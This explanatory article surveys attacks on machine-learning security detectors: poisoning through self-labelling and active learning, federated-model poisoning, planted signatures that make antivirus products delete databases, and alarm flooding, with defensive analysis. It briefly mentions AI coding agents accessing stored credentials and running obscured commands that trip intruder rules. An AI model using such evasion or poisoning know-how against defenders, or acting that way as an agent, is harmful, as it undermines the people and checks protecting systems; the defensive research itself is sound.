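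In May 2025 Dutch police, working with US and Finnish authorities, took down AVCheck, one of the largest of these services. A takedown makes testing less convenient, and seized records may help investigators find customers, but attackers can still buy the same products and test files on their own computers.

### What it costs to reveal less

Owners can hide the score and show only the verdict. This would slow an attack like that of Nicks and colleagues, because the attacker could no longer tell which of two texts with the same verdict came closer to evading the detector. It would not stop Lowd and Meek's search or most of the malware programs, which use only verdicts. Hiding the score would also take useful information away from administrators, who sort flagged mail by score, and analysts, who use scores to decide what to examine first.

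Limiting queries works best against attackers who need many of them. At 100 messages a day per account, Lowd and Meek's median attacks would take between three months and seven years from one account, but between one day and four weeks from 100 accounts. A strict limit also hinders large customers with many files to check, and it is harder to apply on a mail server, which has to handle every message that arrives. An attacker with a good substitute for the detector needs hardly any queries to the target, and one who owns a copy of the product can ignore the limit.

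Owners can also watch for the pattern that a search leaves. The nine test messages in the example above are almost identical and alternate between passing and failing, which few honest senders would produce. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues note that an attacker's purpose is easier to infer when the search starts from the intended attack, and Hoffman warns people planning attacks that probing a system with little exposure may alert its defender. To spot such patterns, the owner has to store and compare past items, including private mail. The comparison can also raise false alarms, because software developers submit one slightly different build after another. Attackers can respond by spreading their queries across accounts.

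A defender can also make the verdict partly random, for example by choosing among several detectors for each item. A binary search then becomes unreliable, because the same message may pass once and fail the next time. Randomising also reduces accuracy, since some items go to a weaker detector. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes an analysis in which the defender's best policy was usually either to choose among the detectors with equal probability, regardless of their accuracy, or not to randomise at all.

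## How do a detector's own decisions corrupt its later training?

Owners can't label everything by hand, so a detector's verdicts often determine what the next version learns. An attacker who gets files past the current version may therefore weaken later versions too, and honest mistakes can spread in the same way. There are four kinds of feedback loop:

- A detector labels its own future training data.
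- One detector's verdicts become another's training labels.
- Analysts check only what the detector flags, so the harmful items it passes never get a true label.
- Many computers contribute to one shared model, so one compromised computer can change the verdicts on all the others.

### When a detector labels its own data

Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) point out in *ADAPT* that customers stay exposed to new malware while its true labels are delayed. One stopgap is pseudo-labelling, in which the detector retrains on its own most confident predictions as if they were true labels.

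Suppose 1,000 files of a new malware type appear, and the detector flags 900 and passes 100. The owner labels every file with the detector's verdict and retrains it. The files look much alike, so the new version gives them all the majority label and catches the 100 that the old one missed. Now suppose the attacker alters the malware until the detector passes 510 of the 1,000. The majority label becomes "harmless", and the retrained detector passes all 1,000. In the next round, every file of this type is labeled "harmless", so the new data contains nothing to correct the error.

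The tipping point depends on the threshold. If the detector misses a share *m* of the type, a model that fits these labels well will give the type a malware score of about 1 − *m*. It flags the type only if that score exceeds the threshold τ, so the error becomes total when

*m* ≥ 1 − τ.

The attacker has to get half the files past the detector when the threshold is 0.5, but only a tenth when it is 0.9. At 0.9, the 10% of misses that retraining corrected above would instead lead the retrained detector to miss every file of that type. Owners who set a high threshold to avoid false positives therefore make it easier for an attacker to trigger this loop.

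The example depends on several assumptions. The missed files must look the same to the detector as the flagged ones. If the missed files instead share a disguise, the detector may learn to treat that disguise as a sign that a file is benign and still flag files without it, as with a backdoor. Every verdict must also count equally in training, however unsure the detector was. The older training data must contain little that resembles the new type, and nobody can supply true labels between rounds.

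Real detectors have failed in a similar way without any attacker. DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector, updated itself with its own labels and did well in its original tests. *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* (Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2021) removed sources of bias from those tests and found that the detector's performance soon fell as the model poisoned itself. According to Alam and colleagues, one of those biases was an unrealistic ratio of harmless apps to malware. Kan and colleagues built an improved version, but it also deteriorated after a short time when it relied only on its own labels. *LFreeDA* (2025) notes that such errors spread fastest when the malware changes a lot.

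Self-labelling works better when change is gradual. Alam and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of points that slowly rotate. A fixed boundary ends up misclassifying most of the points, but a model that relabels them and retrains after each small turn can follow them, because most of its labels are still right at every step. Their method adds three safeguards. It includes the original, correctly labelled files in every retraining. It sets separate confidence thresholds for malware and harmless files, because malware changes more and the detector is less sure about it. It also trains on blends of files, which makes the confidence scores more reliable. The method beat competing ones on five collections of Windows, Android and PDF files. *MORPH* (2024) found that adding some human labels also reduces self-poisoning.

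These safeguards are designed for accidental errors, and an attacker can imitate gradual change, as in the boiling frog attack. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) showed that an attacker can manipulate models that learn from both labelled and unlabelled data by inserting unlabelled examples that make up 0.1% of the dataset. Such examples are easy to insert because owners review unlabelled data less carefully than labelled data.

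### When one detector labels another's data

A second detector can correct the first one's mistakes only if it doesn't make the same ones. Košťál and Jureček studied this with their collection of disguised malware. They imagined that an independent detector labels the disguised files and that an owner then trains on those labels. The result depends on the transferability rate:

transferability rate = files that fool both detectors / files that fool the original target

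At a rate of 0, the labelling detector recognises every disguised file, and the owner's detector learns to catch the disguises. At a rate of 1, the labelling detector labels every disguised file harmless.

Košťál and Jureček set the rate by hand instead of measuring it. They trained 99 detectors on each of two datasets, with disguised files making up between 0.1% and 20% of the training data. In the dataset sorted by malware family, a detector trained without disguised files let through 26.1% of the disguised malware in the test set. One trained with 0.5% disguised files, all wrongly labeled, let through 92.8%. Both detectors had an F1 score of 0.996 on ordinary files, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. As with a backdoor, testing on ordinary files did not reveal the damage.

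Retraining did harm even when far fewer than half the labels were wrong. In the family dataset, it generally helped at wrong-label rates of 0 and 0.1 but hurt at 0.2 and above, whatever the share of disguised files. In the other dataset, which was more varied, it still helped at 0.2 and sometimes at 0.3. A threshold above 0.5 would make retraining harmful at such low rates, as would small groups of similar files, in which most labels can be wrong by chance. The experiment does not show which of these was the cause.

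The 92.8% figure probably overstates the danger. The family dataset covered only 17 malware families, and a detector trained on it caught just 27.5% of the malware in the other dataset, compared with 87.7% in the reverse test. A high transferability rate may also be hard to achieve. The programs that disguised the malware had little success against the newer EMBER2024 detector, and most leading antivirus products resisted them fairly well. If a strong detector supplies the labels, training on disguised malware should improve the owner's detector. However, an attacker who spoofs the scanners' labels directly doesn't need disguises that transfer.

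### When nobody checks what the detector passes

Analysts have time to review only some alerts and almost none of the items that raise no alert. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes the same problem at banks, where investigators can check only a few alerts a day and their findings go back to the fraud detector as labels.

Suppose a detector flags 900 of 1,000 attacks and analysts confirm them. If the owner assumes that everything else was harmless, the other 100 attacks enter the training data with the wrong label. If the owner trains only on items that analysts checked, the training data omits those 100 attacks. The omission does little damage if they resemble the 900, but if they are a different kind of attack, the next version of the detector gets no examples of that kind.

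The owner's statistics won't reveal the problem. If analysts find that 95 of 100 alerts are genuine, that figure would be the same whether the detector had missed five attacks or 5,000. If attackers switch to the kind of attack it misses, the number of alerts falls and the network appears safer.

In spam filtering, the missing labels are often those for blocked mail. Users report spam that reaches their inbox, but many never look in the spam folder, so they don't correct the filter when it blocks good mail. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) warns that this missing feedback can make some classical methods that learn from their mistakes perform very badly.

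An owner can keep a detector's decisions from skewing its training data by having people label a random sample of everything it screens. Hotmail once polled more than 200,000 volunteers a day, asking each to label a randomly chosen message from their own incoming mail, even if the filter had meant it for the junk folder. The poll still left out mail that the system deleted immediately. Random checks also take a lot of work when attacks are rare. If one in 10,000 files that the detector passes is malicious, analysts have to check about 10,000 of them to find one. Following up known incidents takes less work. Fraud investigators typically check all recent transactions on a compromised card, which can uncover fraud that raised no alert.

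### Fooling the drift detector as well

Analysts can also use a drift detector, which scores how much each file differs from the training data, and check the files with the highest scores. To succeed, malware must then be classified as harmless by the malware detector and get a low score from the drift detector.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested attacks on both at once. Their analysts checked the 500 most unfamiliar of a month's 6,212 Windows files or 4,103 Android apps. The attacker knew a tenth of the original training data and practised on substitute models. For Windows files, the attacker could change only the 17 features that Severi and colleagues had found safe to set, and had to find one set of changes that worked on any malware.

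Against the malware detector alone, larger changes worked better. The smallest changes got about 78% of Windows malware through, and the largest got 96% to 100%. When the researchers added CADE, one of two drift detectors they studied, the success rate rose at first as the changes grew, but could then fall. CADE uses an autoencoder to map each file to a point, then measures that point's distance from the centres of the harmless files and the malware. Large changes made the malware detector classify a file as harmless but also put it far from both centres, so it went to the analysts.

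Transcendent, the other drift detector, reacted differently because it measures a file's distance from the boundary between the two classes. A heavily altered file can be far from the centre of the harmless files but still far inside the harmless side of the boundary. CADE then treats it as unfamiliar, while Transcendent treats it as a typical harmless file. An attacker who doesn't know which kind of drift detector the owner uses therefore can't tell how large to make the changes.

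The team also planted a backdoor by adding the same changes, called a trigger, to correctly labelled harmless files. Against the malware detector alone, 100 poisoned Windows files let through 87% to 100% of malware with the trigger, and 1,000 worked at least as well. When a drift detector based on an autoencoder was added, more poison sometimes made the attack less successful. Yang, Lie and Papernot explain that an autoencoder has to keep its training files far enough apart to reconstruct each one. As poisoned files fill the space near the harmless centre, the autoencoder moves files with the trigger farther out, where they look unfamiliar.

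Their measurements only partly support this explanation. In a small autoencoder, increasing the poison from 100 to 1,000 Windows files doubled the average distance of marked malware from the harmless centre, from 1.15 to 2.33, when the attacker had designed the trigger on a similar autoencoder. The distance hardly changed when the trigger had been designed on an ordinary neural network. It also did not grow in a larger autoencoder trained on Windows files, though it did with Android apps.

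The owner in this study retrained on the files that the drift detector rated most unfamiliar, so the attacker also needed the poisoned files to look unfamiliar and the malware that came later to look familiar. The study made it easy for poisoned files to be selected, because every file the owner added during retraining was poisoned. In practice, they would have to compete with ordinary new files for selection.

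### Choosing what the analysts label

Active learning, which Minnei and colleagues used to cut manual labelling, usually sends analysts the items the detector is least sure about. One common measure of certainty is the margin, the gap between the two highest class probabilities. For a detector that gives a file a probability *p* of being malware, this is

margin = |*p* − (1 − *p*)| = |2*p* − 1|.

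The margin is smallest at *p* = 0.5. An attacker who can push a file's score towards 0.5 can therefore get an analyst to label it.

Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021) used this to plant backdoors in image classifiers in *Double-Cross Attacks*. The attacker adds a faint pattern to pictures of one kind, such as Rottweilers, and queries the classifier while adjusting the pattern until the classifier is unsure about the pictures. Because it is unsure, the system sends the pictures to people, who correctly label them as Rottweilers. After retraining, the classifier associates the pattern with Rottweilers, and the attacker can add a stronger version to any other picture to get it labeled a Rottweiler. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label more than 90% of the time, although the attacker's pictures made up less than 0.1% of the training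 data. On two collections of small images, the success rate averaged 68% and 48%.

The team also tried the selection and labelling steps on Amazon's SageMaker service, using their own model as the victim. Every picture with the pattern passed the selection test, and 98.1% received the label the attacker wanted.

In June 2020, SageMaker's default was to send an image to human labelers if its margin, the difference between the model's two highest class probabilities, was below 0.5. In a two-class detector, that would mean any file with a malware probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The service gave the remaining images the model's own label and trained on those too. If a detector were trained this way, an attacker who controls a file's score would also control whether a person or the detector labels it. Attackers could also waste analysts' time. If analysts can label 100 files a day and an attacker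 sends 80 that the detector is very unsure about, the analysts can label only 20 others.

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, measured how much the rule for choosing which data to label helps the attacker. In one test on images, poisoned images made up 0.5% of the new data, and people labelled a tenth of that data. Random selection picked 9% of the poisoned images. Selection by uncertainty picked 29%, and 89% once the attacker had adjusted the images to make the model less certain about them. The backdoor then worked 44% of the time, compared with 16% under random selection.

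That attacker had full access to the model. When Zhi and colleagues designed the poison on a different model, the system selected it no more often than random selection would have, because equally accurate models can be unsure about different images. Double-Cross avoided this problem by querying the target itself with up to about 520,000 images. An attacker who can't probe the detector may therefore gain little from active learning. Owners can also vary the selection rule. *Adversarial Learning: A Critical Review and Active Learning Study* (2017) found that mixing several rules defeated an attack of this kind with little loss of accuracy. None of these studies tested malware analysts, who label programs rather than images.

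### Poisoning a shared model

Some security products learn from their customers' computers without collecting all the raw data. Each computer, or client, builds a small model of what it has seen and sends it to the company, which combines these models into one and sends the result back. This is called federated learning when the clients train the model themselves. The company can't see exactly what happened on each computer, so a compromised client can send false data.

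*A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) describes the problem in a system built by the security company F-Secure. Each client counts how often one program starts another. The company adds up the counts and looks for pairs of common programs that rarely occur together. For example, word processors and command shells both start often, but a word processor that starts a command shell is a strong sign of an attack. The shared model puts each pair into a numbered category, from 1 for ordinary pairs up to higher numbers for more suspicious ones.

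An attacker who controls one client can report a high count for the pair that the attack will use. In tests with 3,149 clients, this moved suspicious pairs into category 1 or 2. The attacker can also report many other rare pairs, which makes the intended pair look less unusual and typically moves it from category 6 to 4.

Taking the median of the clients' counts instead of their sum gives limited protection, even though nearly all clients are honest. The median covers only the clients that report a pair, and most clients never see a rare one. In these tests, at most five honest clients reported each pair. The median stopped a single attacker who inflated one count, but five attackers working together defeated it in almost every case, and ten always did. It also distorted the model when nobody was attacking, and could move a highly suspicious pair all the way to category 1.

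F-Secure's researchers proposed checking each client's model before combining it with the others. For each of nine suspicious categories, they calculated what share of the client's program launches fell into it and how large a share came from a single pair. They used these 18 numbers to learn what honest clients look like and rejected any client that differed too much. The check found all 1,000 poisoned models in each test of both attacks. When they spread an attack across up to 50 clients, it missed at most one. It also changed the shared model much less than the median did.

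The company then ran the check for three months on more than 40,000 client models a day. It rejected between 0.05% and 0.2% of them. There were no known poisoning attacks during the trial, so it measured how often the check rejects honest clients, but not how well it catches real attackers. Many of the rejected models came from servers doing maintenance or computers installing software. Of 20 clients rejected repeatedly, three were running malicious programs, two for authorised security tests and one probably for malware analysis. The researchers designed both test attacks before the check, so the results are little evidence of how well it would catch an attacker who knows the 18 numbers and keeps each within the normal range.

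## How can a detector's alarms be turned against the people it protects?

A detector's mistakes can do harm without any retraining when software acts on its verdicts automatically. Many security products respond to an alarm by blocking a connection, deleting a file, moving it into quarantine (a place where other programs can't open it) or cutting a computer off from the network. An attacker who can make a harmless item look harmful can therefore trigger any of these responses against it. For example, the attacker can get a file deleted without having permission to delete it, because the product has that permission.

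Sometimes the attacker has to poison the detector first, as when spam gets a competitor's email blocked or spoofed labels get a harmless app flagged. In other cases it is enough to copy a pattern that the detector already looks for. (Attackers can also provoke language models into refusing harmless requests.)

### Allergy attacks

In the early 2000s, computer worms could spread faster than people could write signatures for them. Researchers responded with programs that collected suspicious traffic, looked for recurring strings, and sent them to a filter at the edge of the network as new signatures. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) showed how an attacker could make such a program write a signature for legitimate traffic, which they called an allergy attack.

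One such attack was tested on Autograph, a program that generates signatures for a filter to block. When a computer tries and fails to reach many addresses, as a worm does when looking for victims, Autograph marks that computer's later traffic as suspicious. It then cuts this traffic into blocks and turns the most common ones into signatures. The attacker makes a few computers behave like a worm and then repeatedly send a legitimate request, such as the one for a company's home page. Because this request is common in the suspicious traffic, Autograph writes a signature for it, and the filter turns away real visitors.

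As a safeguard, Autograph keeps a list of blocks from normal traffic that it must never use in signatures. Chung and Mok put every block from their three target requests on this list, along with the blocks from five related requests. They then sent random fragments of the targets. Autograph cut the fragments in different places, producing blocks that weren't on the list. With two attacking computers and long enough fragments, at least 80% of rounds produced a signature. Many of the signatures blocked all requests from Internet Explorer, the browser that had generated the targets. The test used recorded attack traffic with no other suspicious traffic mixed in, and Chung and Mok expected an attacker on a live network to need more computers.

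Checking each new signature against a larger sample of normal traffic would not solve the problem. Page addresses on a news site often contain the date, so an attacker could cause a signature to be written for pages that the site will publish next month, and that signature would match nothing in today's traffic. Chung and Mok traced the weakness to signature generators that look for what suspicious items have in common without checking whether it plays any role in an attack. SpamBayes learns from the everyday words in a dictionary attack for the same reason. Chung and Mok judged that the Vigilante system was not vulnerable, because it replays each attack and works out which properties of the input make it succeed.

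### Making a scanner remove its owner's files

An ordinary virus scanner comes with its maker's signatures, so the attacker only has to find one and plant it. In *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks*, Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues (2017) tried this with the free scanner ClamAV and four unnamed commercial products. They took 9,969 malicious files that all five detected and altered them piece by piece to see which parts set off each scanner.

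On average, 38% of the signatures were short patterns that someone could copy into another file. Most of the others were fingerprints of whole files or large sections, which don't work for this attack. The researchers copied 1,147 patterns into harmless Windows programs, and 784 (68%) raised an alarm. The rate ranged from 95% for ClamAV to 23% for one of the commercial scanners. That scanner seemed to check in most cases whether the pattern occurred in a plausible place.

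To use such a pattern against someone else, the attacker has to get it into a file on the victim's computer. Wressnegger and colleagues demonstrated three ways, each with a different scanner:

- Linux keeps a log of failed logins that includes the user names people typed. An attacker who has been guessing passwords can enter a pattern as a user name, and ClamAV then removes the log with the evidence of the attack, if its owner has set it to delete or quarantine infected files.
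- The email program Thunderbird stores many messages together in one file. A single email containing a pattern can make the scanner quarantine or delete the whole inbox.
- The Chrome browser kept its cookies in one database and stored their names unencrypted. A website could set a cookie with a pattern as its name. The scanner then blocked the database, so the user had to log in to other sites again, which gave the attacker a chance to interfere with the login.

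A second scanner on the mail server might stop the malicious email, but only if it looks for the same pattern. About 5% of the signatures fully overlapped with one from another company. A message can therefore pass one company's scanner on the server and set off another's on the recipient's computer.

In an incident resembling these attacks, Microsoft's scanner removed the Bitcoin blockchain file in 2014 because it contained the signature of an old virus. The blockchain is a record of transactions that many users store on their computers. Wressnegger and colleagues describe the incident's origin as unclear, so it may not have been an attack.

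### Deleted databases and incomplete fixes

Six years later the same weakness affected much more valuable files. In *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish*, Bar and Cohen (2023) of the security company SafeBreach reduced a malicious file to a pattern of 15 characters that made Microsoft Defender delete any suitable file containing it. Websites store what visitors type, so an attacker could put the pattern into a registration form and wait for Defender to delete the site's database. The attack worked on several of the most widely used databases, and a Kaspersky product was vulnerable to it on Linux. According to Vumetric's *Researchers claim Windows Defender can be fooled into deleting databases* (2024), the security tools could not undo the deletion.

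In their later talk, *EDR = Erase Data Remotely*, Bar and Cohen (2024) showed Defender deleting the log of its own detections. The damage could also spread beyond one machine, because many companies copy the logs from all their computers into one central system. A pattern planted on one machine can therefore reach the logs that analysts search for signs of an attack.

In April 2023, Microsoft released a fix that stopped Defender from deleting databases, but it could still delete several kinds of log. Bar and Cohen found a way around the fix. Microsoft released another in December, but Bar and Cohen found that four kinds of database were still vulnerable. The problem is hard to fix because real malware could hide in a file that looks like a database or log, so Defender can't ignore those files. Kaspersky replied that the problem was not a security vulnerability, but said it planned improvements.

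Three products that relied on machine learning (from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne) resisted this attack. But an attacker can also misuse a product's response without fooling its detector. In *Aikido Turning EDRs to Malicious Wipers*, Yair (2022) gave security products a file that they correctly flagged, then exploited the delay before deletion to make them delete a different file. SecurityWeek reported that this worked on six of 11 products, including SentinelOne's. In *Bring Your Own EDR*, Morag (2026) used the anti-tampering functions of SentinelOne's product to make files inaccessible on the computer it ran on. SentinelOne has since fixed that flaw. Better detection would not have prevented either attack, because neither depended on a false positive.

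### Flooding analysts with alarms

When people decide how to respond to alarms, an attacker can use up their time. Suppose a company's detector examines a million events a day and catches nine of the ten attacks among them. Each alarm takes an analyst five minutes.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Hours of work | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 83 | 0.9% |
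| 1% | 10,000 | 833 | 0.09% |
| 0.1%, plus 5,000 decoys from an attacker | 6,000 | 500 | 0.15% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. If a share *b* of events are attacks, the detector catches a share *d* of them, and its false positive rate is *f*, then

share of alarms that are real = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, *f* dominates the result even if *d* is close to 1. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, credits Axelsson with first describing this problem for intrusion detection and describes it as still a main cause of alert fatigue more than two decades later.

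Ten analysts working eight hours each can check 960 alarms a day. That is 95% of the alarms on an ordinary day, but only 16% when an attacker adds 5,000 decoys, which make up half a percent of all events. If the analysts pick alarms at random, they will probably find one or two of the nine real attacks. *RADAMS* (2021) calls this kind of flood an informational denial-of-service attack.

The owner can reduce the load by raising the threshold, but this helps only if the decoys score lower than real attacks. An attacker can make them score at least as high by designing them to look as suspicious as possible. The owner then has to switch the detector off or raise the threshold so high that it misses the real attacks too. Either way, the availability attack lets the real attack evade detection without any disguise. In Canale's simulation, a strict limit on false positives let nearly all the attacks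 through even without decoys.

A flood of 5,000 decoys is easier to handle than this example suggests if the decoys all look alike, because software can group similar alarms automatically and an analyst can dismiss them together. The attacker must therefore vary the decoys, or make them resemble the real attack so closely that the analyst dismisses the attack along with them.

### How analysts respond to false alarms

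Plenty of evidence shows that analysts face too many alarms. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) reports that a typical large organisation receives more than 17,000 a week, over half of them false. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) cites measurements from one security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alarms a day. Only 0.01% were successful attacks, or about two to 13 a day. Another 27% were failed attempts, and 49% were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason. The paper also cites interviews in which analysts estimated that close to 99% of alarms were false. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about whether a correct match on harmless activity counts as false.

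There is less evidence about how the alarms affect analysts. *Cry Wolf* (2020) cites research showing that people perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common, but notes that few quantitative experiments have tested this on security analysts. *CORTEX* (2025) gives the data breach at the US retailer Target as an example of real warnings being missed among false alarms. One breach can't show how often that happens, and the false alarms in that case were not decoys set off by an attacker.

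Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U studied nine years of changes to Sigma, a large public collection of hand-written detection rules that many organisations use. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers usually add an exclusion, which tells it to ignore a particular program or folder. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. The researchers suggest that exclusions last because people review a rule when it raises alarms, and an exclusion stops the alarms that would have prompted a review.

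The maintainers didn't seem to take more care with rules that were the collection's only protection against a technique. The 71 exclusions on those rules lasted about as long as exclusions on rules with a backup, though 71 is a small sample. Sigma's maintainers also respond to reports from many organisations, so a single company's security team may behave differently.

Pressure to add exclusions is growing for reasons unrelated to attackers. CraftedSignal's *AI Agents Mimic Adversarial Behavior, Triggering Security Detections* (2026) summarises an analysis by the security company Sophos, which found that AI coding agents on Windows computers set off rules written to detect intruders, for example by accessing stored credentials and running obscured commands. If an owner excluded everything such an agent does, the exclusion would also cover the actions of an intruder who had taken control of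 the agent.

### Undoing, confirming and making exceptions

The simplest protection is to make automatic actions reversible. If the product quarantines a file instead of deleting it, the owner can restore it after a false alarm. Microsoft told Bar and Cohen that Defender quarantines files by default and that customers can turn off automatic actions. Quarantine shortens an outage but doesn't prevent it, because a website still has no database until somebody notices the problem.

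Owners can also require a person to confirm any action on critical files. This works when there are few such files and a delay does little harm, but worms and ransomware can do most of their damage before anyone answers. An attacker can also delay the confirmations by flooding the analysts with alarms. Chung and Mok warned that administrators would switch off a signature generator if they had to check each signature by hand.

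Software makers can remove some of the opportunities for this attack. Wressnegger and colleagues recommend storing content from different senders in separate files, so that the victim of a malicious email loses one message instead of the whole inbox. This is impractical for a log of failed logins, which would need a separate file for each entry. Encrypting stored data with a local key would hide the pattern from the scanner, but it would also prevent other programs from reading the data directly.

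An allowlist, a list of items that the detector must always pass, protects the files on it, but it can never be complete. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026), part of an independent test of antivirus products, points out that no complete collection of legitimate files exists. An allowlist also gives attackers something to imitate. Microsoft's second fix for a false positive in Defender recognised one type of database file by two simple properties of its format. Bar and Cohen gave a known malicious script the same two properties, and Defender let it through.

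Exclusions in Sigma have the same weakness. Of those based on a file's name or location, an attacker could use 64.1% by choosing a suitable file name, without special access to the computer. For another 33.0%, the attacker would first need permission to write to a protected folder. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U advise owners to first review the 12.3% that are both broad and open to anyone, and to leave alone the 18.4% that name one specific file in a protected place.

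An attacker could also try to get a useful exclusion by repeatedly triggering the same rule with harmless activity until the owner tells it to ignore that activity. The study did not look for such cases, and in the rule's history, such an exclusion would look the same as one added for a legitimate reason.

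## When does deploying a detector make attacks easier?

Attackers have found ways past every kind of detector described so far, but a detector that sometimes fails can still be better than none. Deploying a detector makes an attack easier only if the attacker's easiest route to the same goal then takes less effort than it did with no detector. Effort here means everything the attacker has to put in, including money, time and the risk of getting caught.

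### The cheapest-route test

Suppose a criminal wants to copy a company's customer records. The figures in this example are invented. Using malware costs 10, including 5 to get around a rule that staff must phone the sender before opening an unexpected attachment. Logging in with stolen passwords costs 14. The company then installs a detector, which raises the cost of using malware to 25 unless the criminal first poisons the detector, which costs 3.

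| Situation | Malware | Stolen passwords | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Detector works | 25 | 14 | 14 |
| Criminal poisons the detector | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| Company drops the phone rule, detector works | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Company drops the phone rule, criminal poisons the detector | 8 | 14 | 8 |

Poisoning undoes most of the detector's benefit, but the company is still better off than it was with no detector, because the criminal has to poison the detector on top of everything the malware attack already required. Disguising the malware can also only add work, so evasion alone never makes an attack easier than it was without the detector.

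Something else has to change. In the last row, the company has come to trust the detector and has dropped the phone rule. If *g* is the cost of the cheapest way past the detector, and *s* is what the dropped safeguards used to cost the attacker, malware becomes cheaper than before when

*s* > *g*.

Here 5 is greater than 3. The company may not notice its mistake because, while the detector works, the cheapest attack costs 14 with or without the phone rule.

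The test covers only how hard an attack is to carry out, not how much damage it does, how often attackers try, or whether the detector is worth its price.

### Dropped safeguards and less careful users

Risk homeostasis theory holds that people accept a certain level of risk and behave less carefully when a safeguard makes them safer. For example, drivers may go faster once they wear seatbelts.

Jardine's *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software* tested the theory with a survey of 1,072 people. Users of commercial antivirus software were more likely than non-users to report a security incident in the past year, even after Jardine corrected for the possibility that incidents had led people to buy the software. Self-reports are a weak measure here, because antivirus software alerts its users to infections that other people may never notice. By contrast, a Michigan State University study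 linked running antivirus, anti-adware and anti-spyware programs to half the risk of card theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *AV Software Reduces Chance of Credit Card Theft by 50%*. People in both studies had chosen their own software, and those who install three kinds of protection may be careful in other ways.

Neither result shows whether the software changed anyone's behaviour. *Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior* (2016), a project at Carnegie Mellon University, directly examined whether people with antivirus software visit more unsafe sites or decline more security updates. Some written answers implied that people compensate in this way. One participant considered the software necessary because their work took them to many sites they did not fully trust. But this participant may just as well have installed the software because their work was already risky.

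There is better evidence that people become worse at spotting attacks when they see fewer of them. Sawyer and Hancock gave participants 300 emails each, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were most likely to succeed at 1%. The security company Kaspersky notes that the experiment had only 33 participants, all students, but that psychologists generally regard the underlying effect as proven.

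A good filter creates this condition because it removes most attacks before anyone sees them. Suppose that staff with no filter catch 90% of phishing emails. The company installs a filter that stops 95%, and the staff, who now rarely see an attack, catch only 70% of the rest. An ordinary phishing email used to succeed 10% of the time and now succeeds 1.5% of the time (5% × 30%), so the staff's reduced attention does little harm here. But an email disguised so that it always passes the filter succeeds 30% of the time. The attacker then needs about three emails for each success instead of ten. If creating the disguise takes less effort than sending the other seven, the filter has made this attack easier.

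### Powers that did not exist before

A detector can also make attacks easier when its owner removes no other defenses, if it gives attackers a new route. The clearest example is the pattern that made Microsoft Defender delete databases, because the attacker no longer needed permission to delete them.

The new route is useful only for goals that the detector's own actions can achieve, such as deleting a file or blocking a sender. It doesn't help a thief copy the database. A detector may therefore make one kind of attack easier and another harder, and whether its owner benefits depends on which kind attackers are more likely to want.

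### One poisoned source, many customers

Poisoning may be too expensive for an attack on one company but worthwhile if many companies use the same data. Suppose it costs 300 to poison the data a security vendor uses to train its detector. Malware would then cost 310 for a single victim, so the criminal would use stolen passwords instead. If the poisoning is spread over 100 victims, it costs 3 per victim and malware costs 13, as in the third row of the table.

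Adding more victims brings the cost per victim closer to the original 10 but never below it. Attacks become cheaper than they were with no detector only if the customers have also dropped other safeguards. If all of them dropped the phone rule, the cost per victim would fall towards 5.

Hoffman (2021), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several such dependencies in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*. In one hypothetical case, a government agency uses a commercial antivirus product that the vendor keeps retraining on data from all its customers, so events on unrelated networks change how well the product protects the agency. The vendor may also tune the product to the ordinary criminals most customers face, which could leave the agency exposed to a skilled attacker targeting it specifically. Hoffman sees similar risks in open-source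 tools, models that many customers' computers train together, and shared collections such as VirusTotal.

Hoffman argues from how the systems work and did not measure any of these effects. The later label-spoofing experiments on VirusTotal support only the first step of the argument, that outsiders can tamper with a shared source.

Sharing also helps defenders. When one customer discovers an attack, the vendor can protect all the others, as BlackBerry did when it sent out its fix for the Cylance bypass. Poisoning is worth the effort only if the attacker uses it against many victims, but each use gives someone another chance to discover it.

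### Accuracy against robustness

Owners can try to make a detector robust, meaning that it keeps working when someone tries to deceive it. Hoffman's December 2021 report is mainly about the accuracy lost by doing so, which he calls the accuracy-robustness tradeoff. He borrows the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. Snow was a useful clue, but anyone could fake it. Stopping the classifier from using snow makes it harder to fool but worse at recognising wolves.

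The standard method is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the detector on altered examples:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max ℓ(*f*_θ(*x*ᵢ′), *y*ᵢ), where *x*ᵢ′ can be anything in B(*x*ᵢ)

For each training example *x*ᵢ, the developer searches a permitted set of alterations B for the one that produces the highest loss ℓ. For images, B might contain every alteration that changes no pixel by more than a small amount. Training then adjusts the detector's weights θ so that it still gives the altered example the correct label *y*ᵢ. This prepares the detector only for the alterations in B.

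Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, give typical figures for a small image classifier. Adversarial training raised its accuracy under a strong attack from 2% to 52%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 93% to 83%.

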